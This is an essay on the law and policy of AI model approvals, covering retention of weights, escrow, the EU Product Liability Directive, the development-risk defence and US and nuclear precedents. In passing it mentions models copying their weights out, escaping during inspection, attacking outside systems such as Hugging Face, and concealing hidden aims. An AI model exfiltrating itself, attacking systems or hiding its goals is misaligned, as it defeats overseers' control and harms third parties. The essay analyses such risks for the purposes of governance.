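An inspector opening an archive should begin by repeating the original tests. If the archived Linnet completes seven of the ten stages, as it did in January, the inspector can go on to September's method with some confidence. If it completes only four, something is missing or the file is wrong, and a failure with the new method would prove very little. The European Commission's Safety and Security chapter already calls for tests that others can reproduce using the same data, code and conditions. It suggests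 that developers might securely give the AI Office their test data, a description of the computing environment and their elicitation techniques. Those materials would be a good start to an archive, but the inspector would also need the model.

### What the law makes developers keep

Measure 10.1 of the same chapter requires developers to keep, for at least ten years after a model's release, detailed descriptions of its architecture, its place in larger systems, its evaluations and their results, and its safety measures. The weights are not on the list. If Linnet's developer deleted the model on the day it left the market, then nine years after its release the AI Office could still read how the developer had tested it, but the Office's power to seek access to the model would be of no use.

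The chapter addresses a similar problem with serious incidents. Relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer learns of an incident, so signatories must set up record-keeping in advance. They must keep what they gather about incidents for at least five years. The same reasoning supports keeping weights, since nobody knows when a model is retired whether it will later come under suspicion.

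American state laws also concentrate on documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and to keep for five years any information they redact. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, for as long as the model was deployed and five years afterward. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. Neither state requires developers to keep weights, and without them outsiders cannot repeat a test on the model, however detailed the records are.

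Evidence law may fill part of this gap. In American litigation, a party that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant electronic evidence, and a judge can penalise it for failing to. Families have been suing OpenAI since August 2025, and seven lawsuits that November alleged that GPT-4o had manipulated users emotionally over long conversations. The plaintiffs could argue that the weights of the versions involved are relevant evidence. In the EU, a court may presume that a product was defective if its maker does not disclose evidence, which gives developers another reason to keep it. But the American duty begins only when a developer can reasonably expect a lawsuit, so one that deletes an apparently harmless model years before anyone discovers a problem has probably not breached any duty.

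### Proof of retention and escrow

Outsiders cannot easily check a promise to keep weights, because a developer could delete a retired model without anyone noticing. A scheme called proof of retention would reveal such a deletion. When a developer archives a model, it records a fingerprint of the file in a public register. The fingerprint is a short string of characters, calculated from the file, that changes if any digit of the file changes. The developer must also prove at regular intervals that it still holds the file, because it could otherwise save the fingerprint and delete the file.

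In outline, the developer first adds redundant data, so that it could rebuild the file after losing a small part of it, and then divides the result into blocks. At each check, public random numbers select some of the blocks, and the developer publishes a short proof that it holds those blocks and that they match the registered fingerprint. It cannot predict the selection, so it has to keep all of them. If it has lost a fraction f of the blocks and each check samples k, the chance that the check misses the loss is roughly

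(1 − f)^k.

If 1% of the blocks are missing and a check samples 460 blocks, the chance that it fails to detect the loss is 0.99^460, or just under 1%. A much smaller loss could escape several checks, but the redundant data would repair it. Anyone can verify the proof, which need not reveal the weights and creates no extra copy to steal.

A matching fingerprint does not prove that the registered file is the model the developer released. A developer could register a file of zeros and keep it for thirty years, and the fingerprint would still match. An auditor therefore has to run the file and compare its replies with those of the live service, ideally at release. Years later, an auditor could compare the file's replies with old logs, but that is weaker evidence because neighbouring versions of a model often answer alike. Developers also tend to serve compressed copies with rounded weights, each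 with its own fingerprint, so the auditor should register the copies that users dealt with.

If a developer goes out of business, it stops proving that it still has the weights. Mowshowitz identified this gap in Anthropic's original promise and suggested that the company arrange for somebody else to take over the weights. Escrow would do that. The developer deposits a copy with an independent custodian, who hands it over when a stated event occurs, such as bankruptcy or an order from a regulator. The copy survives the developer's collapse, and a regulator can obtain it even if the developer refuses to cooperate, whereas proof of retention only shows that the file exists. But a second organisation then has to protect extremely valuable weights. Encryption reduces the risk, particularly if the developer splits the key among five holders so that using it requires any three of them.

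For most models I would be wrong to treat these as rivals—

a developer can publish proofs while it is in business, and can sign a contract now under which a custodian takes over the weights if it fails.

### Cost, theft and orders to delete

Storing a model's weights is cheap. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. At $20 per terabyte per month, one copy costs $480 a year, and three copies kept for ten years cost $14,400. Storing one copy of the final model and twenty intermediate checkpoints of the same size would cost about $10,000 a year.

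Keeping an old model ready for the public costs much more than storing its weights. As Mowshowitz explains, engineers have to keep it compatible with changing systems, and the company must either leave machines idle for it or make users wait while it loads. Inspectors can wait for it to load, and if they rented 24 chips at $3 an hour each, two weeks of continuous testing would cost about $24,000. Getting ten-year-old software to run on new chips may be harder, so developers should test their archives every few years.

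Häggström raises a more serious objection. He imagines that Anthropic discovers, after releasing a model, that the model has extremely dangerous abilities, perhaps in building biological weapons or improving itself. The company must then be able to shut it down quickly. Keeping the weights might be "unacceptably reckless", because an outsider could steal them, or the model or a related one could copy them out. Häggström thinks this situation is plausible enough that Anthropic should not have promised to keep the weights. Inspectors would also want the weights most in this situation, because new knowledge has overturned the verdict on a model that has not changed.

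A reader of Häggström's essay proposed keeping such a model at a high-security site with no network connection, where researchers could study it until a fixed date for permanent deletion. This would protect against escape better than against theft. AI models can attack outside systems. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, report that OpenAI's models carried out a cyberattack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which disclosed it in July. But weights on a disconnected drive do nothing until somebody loads them, so the model could escape only during an inspection. Theft would still be possible, though it would take an insider or a break-in. While the model was on sale, its weights were on many connected servers, and the developer removes most of the danger by wiping those.

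Deletion also has drawbacks for safety. The developer's other models may share the dangerous ability, and researchers would want to learn how the tests missed it. If somebody has already stolen a copy, deleting the original leaves defenders without the model the thief still has. Even so, Häggström is right that an unconditional promise to keep the weights is a mistake. *Model weight preservation* finds his worry fairly compelling and expects a promise with safety exceptions to be more credible than an absolute one. But a developer facing lawsuits over a dangerous model has a motive to destroy evidence and claim the safety exception, so a regulator or court should have to agree before the developer deletes the last copy.

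Privacy law can require developers to delete a model's weights. The EU's data-protection regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, stated in December 2024 that authorities may order the erasure of a model developed with unlawfully processed data. Better methods of extracting training data could reveal personal data in a model that seemed free of it when the developer archived it. The right to erasure has exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims, so a statutory duty to keep weights would protect a developer better than a voluntary promise. Logs are more sensitive than weights because they contain users' conversations, so developers should keep them for a shorter time or keep only a sample.

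In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models as a remedy for misusing data. Everalbum, a photo-storage company, agreed in 2021 to delete the facial-recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a similar order in 2022 over data its Kurbo app had collected from children without proper parental consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete photos from its facial-recognition system, along with any models derived from them, after the Commission alleged that the system had wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves.

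These orders stop companies from profiting from data they should not have used, but they can also destroy evidence. A shopper whom Rite Aid's system had wrongly flagged might later want an expert to test it. The Commission could end the company's commercial benefit at once and still preserve the evidence by ordering it to delete every working copy and give one encrypted copy to a custodian. The custodian would open the copy only for a court or regulator and destroy it after a fixed period. People whose data the model contains would have to wait longer for its full deletion, so the period should be short unless someone has brought a claim.

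## The case for letting liability correct mistaken approvals

Advocates of liability would let January's approval of Linnet stand. If a later tool showed that Linnet had been dangerous all along, the people it had harmed could claim compensation from its developer. Nobody would have to set an expiry date for the approval or decide whether a new test method was good enough to reopen it. Because the developer might have to pay, it would have a reason from the start to look for hidden faults itself.

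The argument depends on developers knowing more about their models than anyone else. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a bill the campaign group drafted for American states to adopt, says that developers have "functionally exclusive access" to the design choices, training data and test results that determine whether a model is reasonably safe. A regulator mostly sees what the developer shows it. In promoting a companion bill, the institute (2026) argues that strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, gives developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release.

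### New evidence and new rules

A court can judge an old release by later discoveries without changing the rules after the event. Suppose that in January the law already makes developers pay for harm from defective models, and that September's method shows Linnet was defective in January. If a court orders the developer to pay, it is applying a rule the developer knew about, and only the evidence is new. A legislature would be changing the rules after the event if it first passed that rule in October and applied it to models already on sale.

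The distinction is harder to apply when the rule refers to what people knew. If developers must pay for every defect, September's discovery may be enough for a claimant to prove a defect. If they must pay only for defects that somebody could have discovered at the time, the developer can also use the discovery, by arguing that nobody could have found the defect in January because the method did not exist. European lawyers call this the development risk defence, and Americans usually call it the state-of-the-art defence.

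The defence has been controversial since the 1970s. Izquierdo Grau, in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, traces it to the thalidomide scandal, in which a drug prescribed for nausea in pregnancy caused malformations in about 4,000 babies in Germany. A 1976 draft of the European product liability directive made manufacturers liable even for defects that science could not yet detect. The European Parliament proposed an exemption in 1979. The final 1985 text included the defence but let each member state remove it.

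### What the new European directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces the 1985 directive and expressly covers software. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

The Directive applies only to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive, which did not mention software, still governs earlier products. The new rules therefore do not cover models on sale today, whatever later tools reveal about them.

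The Directive also allows only natural persons to recover, and only for losses that follow from death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, or the loss of non-professional data. If Linnet breaks into a company's network and the company loses a month's sales, the company must seek compensation under other law. Hugging Face would have to do the same after the attack by OpenAI's models.

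Under Article 10, the claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But a court can presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what is to be presumed is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

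Under the development risk defence in Article 11(1)(e), the developer escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. These rules can conflict in an AI case, because a more obscure defect makes it easier both for the claimant to show that proof is excessively difficult and for the developer to show that nobody could have discovered the defect.

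Member states can remove the defence. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg did so for all products, Spain for food and medicines, and France for products derived from the human body. Article 18 lets states keep such measures if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026, so the list of opt-outs could still change until then. A state can also introduce a new exception later, but only on grounds of public interest and for specific categories of product, which could include AI models.

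States must write the Directive into national law by the same date. If a state is late, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the Directive's text against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

### A release in 2027 and a discovery in 2029

Suppose Linnet's developer releases it in the EU in March 2027, after tests indicate that it cannot break into networks unaided. In 2029 researchers publish a method that shows it can. In 2030 an intruder uses Linnet to get into a hospital's network and alters records, so a patient receives the wrong dose of a drug and suffers lasting injury. Under Article 13, the acts of third parties such as the intruder do not reduce the developer's liability to the patient. The patient would still need to persuade the court that a model with this ability was less safe than people were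 entitled to expect. The developer's own statement that Linnet lacked the ability would help the patient show this.

The development risk defence then depends on the date the court uses to assess knowledge. The Directive refers to the time when the product reached the market "or" the period when it was within the manufacturer's control. A developer could argue that it needs to show the defect was undiscoverable at only one of these times, and that nobody could have discovered Linnet's ability in March 2027. That reading would make the reference to control almost pointless. The preamble to the Commission's 2022 proposal, which Izquierdo Grau quotes, refers only to knowledge while the product was within the manufacturer's control. A court would therefore probably expect the developer to show that the defect remained undiscoverable throughout that period.

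Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if, among other things, it "has the ability to supply software updates or upgrades". A developer that runs Linnet on its own servers has this ability in 2030. The 2029 method is public by then, so the defence should fail.

The answer is less clear if the developer published Linnet's weights and the intruder ran a downloaded copy. The developer can post corrected weights, but it cannot make anyone install them. The definition mentions an ability to supply updates but not to impose them, so a claimant could argue that the developer still had control. The developer would reply that a new set of weights is a new product, and that its control over the old one ended when people downloaded it.

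| When the harm occurs | Model on the developer's servers | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2028, before the new method | Uncertain, because control continued past the discovery | Defence probably succeeds |
| 2030, after the new method | Defence probably fails | Defence may succeed, depending on whether posting new weights counts as control |

If a court accepts the developer's argument about downloads, developers will have a stronger defence for models they can no longer withdraw than for those they can. The Directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, though a company that gives away model weights to promote a paid service could still be acting commercially.

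In the entry for harm in 2028, nobody could have discovered the defect before the harm happened. But the Directive, read literally, covers the whole period of control, which includes 2029. The developer could therefore lose its defence because it was still hosting the model when the method appeared. A court might avoid this result by considering only what was known when the harm happened. Otherwise a developer could be better off withdrawing a sound model early than keeping it on sale while inspection methods improve.

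The patient has three years to sue from the date they knew, or reasonably should have known, about the injury, the defect and the developer's identity. If investigators trace the intrusion to Linnet in 2031, that period runs until 2034. But the right to compensation also expires ten years after the product reached the market, in March 2037, unless the patient has already sued. This limit extends to 25 years, until March 2052, only if the injury was slow to appear.

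That exception does not cover a defect that is discovered late. If the method that revealed the defect arrived in 2038, a patient whose injury had been obvious since 2030 would be too late to sue, even if the case had been impossible to prove earlier. The exception is better suited to a drug that takes decades to cause cancer than to a model whose effects are immediate but whose faults stay hidden.

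### When a risk counts as known

European courts make the defence hard to establish. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Commission complained that British law excused a producer if a maker of similar products could not be expected to have discovered the defect. The Court of Justice dismissed the complaint, partly because no British court had yet misapplied the rule. But it held that the directive refers to the most advanced knowledge, regardless of the industry's usual practice or what the producer knew, provided only that this knowledge was accessible.

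Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court, illustrated accessibility with the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes in Chinese in a journal that does not circulate outside the region. A European manufacturer could hardly be expected to have read it. Izquierdo Grau observes that machine translation and AI have made it harder to plead such ignorance. Linnet's developer would certainly be expected to know about methods on public preprint servers. It might not be expected to know about a method that a rival kept secret. However, a court would be unlikely to excuse a developer whose own staff had found the defect.

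Many discoveries about AI models may not involve new knowledge in this sense. The 2029 method might combine note-keeping, retries and a web browser, all of which researchers had described before March 2027. The claimant's expert could then argue that anyone could have discovered Linnet's ability at release by combining them. The developer would have a stronger defence if the discovery depended on a tool that detects a hidden aim in the model's activations, using mathematics that nobody had published in 2027.

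The developer's position also depends on how a court describes the defect, as *A v National Blood Authority* (2001) showed. The claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors had known since the 1970s that some donated blood carried an unidentified form of hepatitis, but for part of the relevant period they had no test that could detect it in a particular bag. Mr Justice Burton, in the English High Court, rejected the defence because it covered only unknown risks. Once a risk was known, a producer that kept supplying the product was liable for the harm, even if it could not tell which bags were infected.

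A claimant could compare models with bags of blood. Every serious developer knows that tests can miss dangerous abilities, and many say so in their reports. If the defect is "an ability that the tests missed", the risk was known in 2027 and the defence fails for almost any model.

The comparison has weaknesses. A blood service knew which disease it feared and roughly how often it occurred, whereas a developer may know only that some tests sometimes miss something. An infected bag also differed from what the service meant to supply, while every copy of Linnet has the same weights. If a general awareness that science is incomplete counted as knowledge of the risk, the defence would protect nobody, yet the EU's legislators deliberately kept it in 2024. A court is therefore more likely to ask whether people knew of the particular kind of failure. Unexpected success at hacking would then count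 as known by 2027, but a type of concealment that nobody had imagined would not.

Other courts may not follow the English judgment. In 1999 an Amsterdam court let a blood supplier use the defence because its donor had been infected with HIV too recently for tests to detect it. English judges have since criticised other parts of Mr Justice Burton's reasoning, about how to decide whether a product is defective.

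The new Directive does not bind Britain, which is reconsidering its own law. The Law Commission's *Product liability*, a consultation that opened in October 2026, provisionally proposes to treat AI systems as products, let courts presume a defect in cases of exceptional difficulty, and allow 25 years for claims over latent harm. It would keep the existing defences but update them for digital products. The law firm Freshfields notes that the project's questions include whether the state-of-the-art defence needs amending because software can change after sale. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed liability and redress among the gaps in British AI rules.

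### What American courts decided about unknowable dangers

New Jersey's Supreme Court briefly rejected the defence for products sold without adequate warnings. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), asbestos companies argued that nobody could have known of the danger when they sold their products. The court held them liable anyway. It reasoned that manufacturers could spread the cost among customers through prices, that juries would struggle to determine what scientists could have known decades earlier, and that liability for unknown dangers would encourage companies to invest in safety research. Advocates of AI liability give the same last reason.

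Within two years the court confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), a case about an antibiotic that had discoloured a child's teeth. It held that a company's duty to warn depends on what it knew or should have known when it sold the product. The court also made two concessions that would matter for AI. The manufacturer has to prove that the information was not available, and once it learns of the danger it must warn people as soon as it reasonably can. Under this approach, Linnet's developer might owe nothing for 2028 but still be liable for staying silent after 2029.

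California reached a similar position in another asbestos case, *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991). Its Supreme Court allowed the company to defend itself by showing that the best scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the risk, but not by showing that its competitors also gave no warnings. The American Law Institute's influential 1998 restatement of product liability law likewise limits claims about design and warnings to foreseeable risks. An American claimant who relies on a new inspection method therefore usually needs evidence that the danger was knowable at release, or that the developer failed to act once it became known.

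### Statutes that reach back

A legislature can go further than courts and attach new liability to old conduct. The best-known American example is CERCLA, the 1980 law that makes companies pay to clean up hazardous waste. Courts have applied it to waste that companies dumped before the law passed. In a leading 1986 case, a federal appeals court upheld the liability of a chemical company and its officers for drums of waste that the company had buried on a Missouri farm in 1971. A polluter is liable under the law even if it was careful by the standards of the time.

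In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the US Supreme Court held that judges should presume a statute does not increase liability for past conduct unless Congress clearly says otherwise. A legislature can meet this requirement by stating in the statute that the increased liability applies to past conduct.

*Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998) concerned a statute that imposed liability retroactively. The 1992 law required a company that had stopped mining coal in 1965 to help fund health care for retired miners, at a cost of perhaps $50 million to $100 million. Five justices found this unconstitutional. Four of them considered it a taking of property because the burden was severe, fell on a few companies that could not have anticipated it, and was out of proportion to their past conduct. The fifth rejected the property argument and relied on due process. Extremely retroactive liability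 therefore risks being struck down, but the case provides no clear test for when.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senator Dick Durbin introduced as *S. 2937* (2025), would plainly satisfy *Landgraf* because it covers any lawsuit that starts after enactment, regardless of when the conduct or the harm occurred. A developer could face a federal claim over a model it released and retired years before. However, a claim about missing warnings would succeed only if the developer knew of the risk, or should have foreseen it from "then-existing scientific and technical knowledge", and a design claim would normally have to concern foreseeable risks too.

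The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill is more moderate on timing. It would cover every model regardless of release date, but only for harm that occurs after the bill takes effect. A developer could therefore withdraw a hosted model before any new liability arises, but could not withdraw published weights. The bill is harsher than the Senate's on knowledge, because following the state of the art would not by itself prevent a court from finding a model defective.

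Developers who release models now would find it harder than Eastern Enterprises did to claim surprise, because legislators were publicly discussing liability before those models existed. The argument for retroactive liability is weaker for older models, whose makers could not account for the risk in their prices or designs.

### Bills in late 2026

In the first week of December, a bipartisan group in the US House of Representatives circulated a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, although most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. The phrase "unintended actions" fits a model that attacks a network on its own initiative better than it fits the hospital example, where the intruder intended what Linnet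 did. The announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), emphasised civil penalties and emergency powers rather than liability.

*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported in October that a separate CLAIM Act, proposed by Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. A Senate draft in September combined a duty of care for AI companies with an override of state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By December, however, none of the three main frontier AI bills would displace stronger state laws, as Hashim and colleagues note. That leaves room for state liability acts of the kind the Future of Life Institute has drafted.

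The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules and centre-right members replied that the AI Act was sufficient. One Green member compared AI with a phone charger that explodes. The comparison supports liability for ordinary defects, but a charger's maker can usually find such a fault by testing. The comparison therefore does not settle who should pay when no existing test could have found the fault.

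*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a further dispute over harm that models cause during testing, before commercial release. The Product Liability Directive helps little in such cases, because a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service.

### Whether developers would look

The case for liability depends on whether it would make developers look for hidden defects. A calculation with invented figures shows when it would. Before releasing Linnet, the developer can spend k on a better test that is certain to reveal a certain kind of defect. The defect is present with probability p and costs r to fix. If the developer misses it, people suffer harm worth D, and the developer has to pay for a share s of that harm. Testing saves the developer money when

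k + pr < psD.

Suppose a test costs $3 million, the chance of a defect is 10%, repairing it costs $10 million, and an unrepaired defect would cause $200 million in harm. Testing then costs $4 million on average, including repairs. Not testing costs the developer $20 million on average if it must pay for all the harm, but nothing if the development risk defence protects it completely. On these figures, the developer has a financial reason to test only if it expects to pay for more than 20% of the harm.

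The defence still gives developers a reason to use methods that others have published, because a court judges them by the most advanced accessible knowledge, not by what they chose to learn. But it gives them little reason to invent new methods, and a new method can expose them to liability. Once a company publishes a better test, it can no longer say that nobody could have discovered the defects that test reveals. This was the point of *Beshada*, and it is the best argument for removing the defence for AI models.

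Removing it would not overcome a developer's reluctance to investigate after release. Suppose that Linnet has already caused $80 million of the $200 million in harm, and that victims have a 50% chance of proving their claims without the new test. Not testing would cost the developer $10 million on average. Testing would cost it $12 million on average, because the earlier victims could recover in full if the test found the defect. The developer would have tested before release, but now it does better by not testing, even though testing would prevent $120 million of further harm if the defect exists.

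Legislators could reduce this incentive by limiting the damages of a developer that finds and reports its own defect promptly, or by increasing those of one that avoids looking. The Future of Life Institute's bill requires developers to keep test results and logs for at least six years and lets a court draw an adverse inference if the records are missing. That discourages a company from destroying evidence but does not make it create any. Outside testers don't share the developer's motive to avoid looking, so liability works better when they have access to the model.

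The need to prove causation weakens the incentive further. The patient has to connect the injury with an intrusion, the intrusion with Linnet, and Linnet's part in it with the defect. The intruder may have used three models, or might have succeeded with another one if Linnet had refused. Logs can show what Linnet did, and the preserved weights can show whether it could do it again, but if the intruder ran a downloaded copy, the intruder has the logs. The presumptions in Article 10 help a claimant whose case is already likely to be true, but not someone who never learns that a model was involved.

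A developer also cannot pay more than it has. If Linnet's developer has only $30 million, its expected cost of not testing falls to $3 million, less than the cost of testing, even under the strictest law. The Directive lets member states use or set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money. The AI LEAD Act would make the deployer, the business that uses or operates the model, liable in the developer's place. Both measures help victims, and the Act also gives businesses a reason to avoid financially weak developers, but neither restores the developer's own incentive to test.

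The problem is worst for catastrophes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would impose strict liability when a model causes at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness to 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers that publish weights would be strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release, which closes part of the gap for downloaded models. The bill justifies strict liability on the grounds that no victim or business customer could absorb or insure against harm on such a scale. But a large enough disaster would bankrupt the developer too, and a company has no financial incentive to prevent losses beyond what it can pay.

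To get around this limit, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts award extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, so that developers pay for the risk while they still have the money. If Linnet disrupted one hospital in a way that could have disabled a thousand, the developer would pay for some of the wider risk. But juries would have to estimate the probability of disasters that never happened, and a large accident may happen without a small one first.

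American nuclear reactor operators must carry private insurance, and if the damages from an accident exceed that coverage, they all contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. A similar pool for AI would pay victims more reliably than a single developer could, and would give each company a reason to care about its rivals' testing. Insurers would want to inspect the models they covered and reconsider the terms at renewal. If a developer could not operate without insurance, it would need a fresh approval every year or so from an insurer with its own money at risk.

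## The case for approvals that stay final

Defenders of finality would leave Linnet's January approval in force after September's discovery. By then a hospital may have rebuilt its appointments system around the model, trained its staff to use it and ended the contract with its old supplier. If the approval lapses, the hospital suffers for a mistake it did not make and could not have detected. If it had known the approval might end in any month, it would have relied on Linnet less, or not at all. The end can come suddenly, as with the withdrawal that the US government forced on Anthropic, over its objection, in June 2026.

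Inspection methods will also keep improving, so if every better test reopens old approvals, no approval will ever be final. People also know least about a test's reliability when it is new. When a research group announces a probe that detects hidden aims, for example, nobody yet knows how often it raises false alarms. A developer that loses its approval to a false alarm loses as many customers as one whose model was dangerous.

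Where approval is voluntary, developers also need a reason to apply. Suppose a certificate brings in v a year in extra sales, the developer discounts future income at a yearly rate r, and new tests end such certificates λ times a year on average. The certificate is then worth

v/(r + λ).

In an invented example, a certificate is worth $3 million a year to a developer and the discount rate is 10%. A certificate that never lapses is then worth $30 million, while one that lapses every five years on average (λ = 0.2) is worth only $10 million. If certification costs $12 million, the developer will apply for the permanent certificate. If only the other kind is available, the developer won't apply, and the certifier will never examine the model.

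### Judging an old decision by its outcome

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how this hindsight bias affects findings of negligence in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). Some participants acted as officials at a hearing and decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood. Others acted as jurors after a flood and decided whether the city had been negligent not to pay for it. Both groups had essentially the same evidence about the risk. Only 24% of the officials thought the precaution worthwhile, but 57% of the jurors found the city negligent. Warning jurors about hindsight bias made no significant difference.

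Knowing the outcome also sways experts. Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to rate the care in 21 real cases. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. Judges did better on a different legal question, whether the police had good grounds for a search. In experiments with about 900 judges, Rachlinski, Chris Guthrie and Andrew Wistrich (2011) found that knowing the search had turned up evidence had little effect on their answers.

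These results support finality when the issue is blame. Jurors who hear that an intruder used Linnet to injure a patient will probably overestimate how easily its developer could have foreseen the injury. But someone who reruns the network test with September's method only has to find out whether Linnet gets through, not judge what anyone should have known in January. Hindsight bias is therefore a stronger objection to damages for past conduct than to reopening an approval for the future.

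### The threshold for changing a licensed reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors that operate for decades, while knowledge of earthquakes, materials and human error keeps changing. Its backfit rule limits when it can make an owner alter a plant because of a new requirement or a new interpretation of an old one. According to NRC guidance, the formal review this involves gives both the agency and owners discipline and predictability.

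Under section 50.109, *Backfitting*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, the NRC must normally show in a documented analysis that a change would bring "a substantial increase in the overall protection" of public health and safety or of security, and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs. The analysis includes the risk of a radioactive release, the radiation dose to workers, the cost of shutting the plant down and the added complexity.

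The NRC does not have to pass this test if the plant breaches its licence, the agency's rules or the owner's written commitments. The test also does not apply when a change is necessary for adequate protection, the minimum level of safety at which a reactor may run, or when the agency redefines that level. The NRC must order any change that adequate protection requires. In an emergency it can act first and write up its reasons later. A federal appeals court struck down an earlier version of the rule in 1987 because it could have let the agency weigh costs even where adequate protection was at stake.

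After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered operators of American reactors to prepare for a long loss of power. It treated the order as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to show that the benefits justified the cost.

A dispute over two Illinois plants, Byron and Braidwood, had the opposite outcome. In 2015 NRC staff told their owner, Exelon, that the plants did not comply with requirements for certain safety valves, although the agency had accepted Exelon's analysis more than a decade earlier. The staff relied on the compliance exception. Exelon appealed, and in 2016 the agency's executive director ruled in its favour because the staff had changed their view of what the rules required, while neither the plants nor the facts about them had changed.

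The rule may not last in this form. It was still in force in July 2026, but a May 2025 executive order required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale within 18 months.

### Time limits and closed judgments

A statute of repose ends liability a fixed number of years after a product's sale. An ordinary limitation period usually starts when someone suffers an injury or discovers its cause, but a repose period can run out before the injury happens. The EU's ten-year cut-off for product claims works this way.

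The best-known American example is the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994. It bars most suits against the makers of small aircraft over accidents that happen more than 18 years after delivery to the first buyer. It covers aircraft with fewer than 20 passenger seats that are not in scheduled passenger service. Each replacement part has its own 18-year period. The Act does not protect a manufacturer that knowingly misled the Federal Aviation Administration about a defect or concealed one, and people injured on the ground can still sue.

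American factories delivered nearly 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 but fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and manufacturers blamed lawsuits over old planes. Cessna, which had stopped making small piston-engined aircraft in 1986, resumed production after the Act passed. Deliveries reached about 2,800 in 2000. The Act probably helped, but the economy was also growing strongly, and output never returned to its earlier level.

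Congress chose an 18-year repose period for aircraft on the assumption that flying would by then have exposed nearly all serious design faults. Ordinary use of an AI model is less likely to reveal what it can do with a method nobody has invented yet, and the developer may retire the model within two years. A repose period for AI would therefore matter mostly for downloaded weights, which people can keep using indefinitely.

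Courts protect their own decisions more strictly. Once a case has ended, the losing side generally can't bring the same claim again, even if the decision was wrong. In *Federated Department Stores v. Moitie* (1981), the US Supreme Court applied this rule to plaintiffs who had not appealed, although others with nearly identical claims had appealed and won. Under Rule 60(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party can ask a court to reopen a judgment because of newly discovered evidence, but only within a year, and only if the party could not have found the evidence with reasonable diligence in time to seek a new trial. A judge can lift or change a continuing order, such as a ban on selling a product, much later if the order is no longer fair.

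Suppose a patient sues Linnet's developer in 2028 and loses because the expert witnesses find no defect. An inspection method published in 2030 would come too late for that patient. A second patient could still sue, because the first judgment does not bind someone who took no part in the case. But if the developer had lost, other claimants might have been able to hold the developer to the finding of a defect. A court victory therefore gives a developer much less security than a regulatory approval that blocks every similar claim.

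### Approval as a defence in court

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) arose after a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had reviewed the device in detail and approved it before it went on sale. The federal statute on medical devices bars states from imposing safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones. The Supreme Court held that a damages claim over the approved design or label would impose such a requirement, so the Riegels could not sue on that basis. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's requirements.

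A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court upheld a damages award against Wyeth, the maker of an FDA-approved drug. Diana Levine had lost part of her arm to gangrene after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug by a risky method. The label warned of the danger but did not rule out the method. The statute had no clause displacing state claims over prescription drugs, so Wyeth had to show that it could not have obeyed both federal and state law. It failed because FDA rules let a manufacturer strengthen a warning in response to new information before the agency approves the change. New information includes a fresh analysis of old data, which is close to what a new inspection method provides for an old model.

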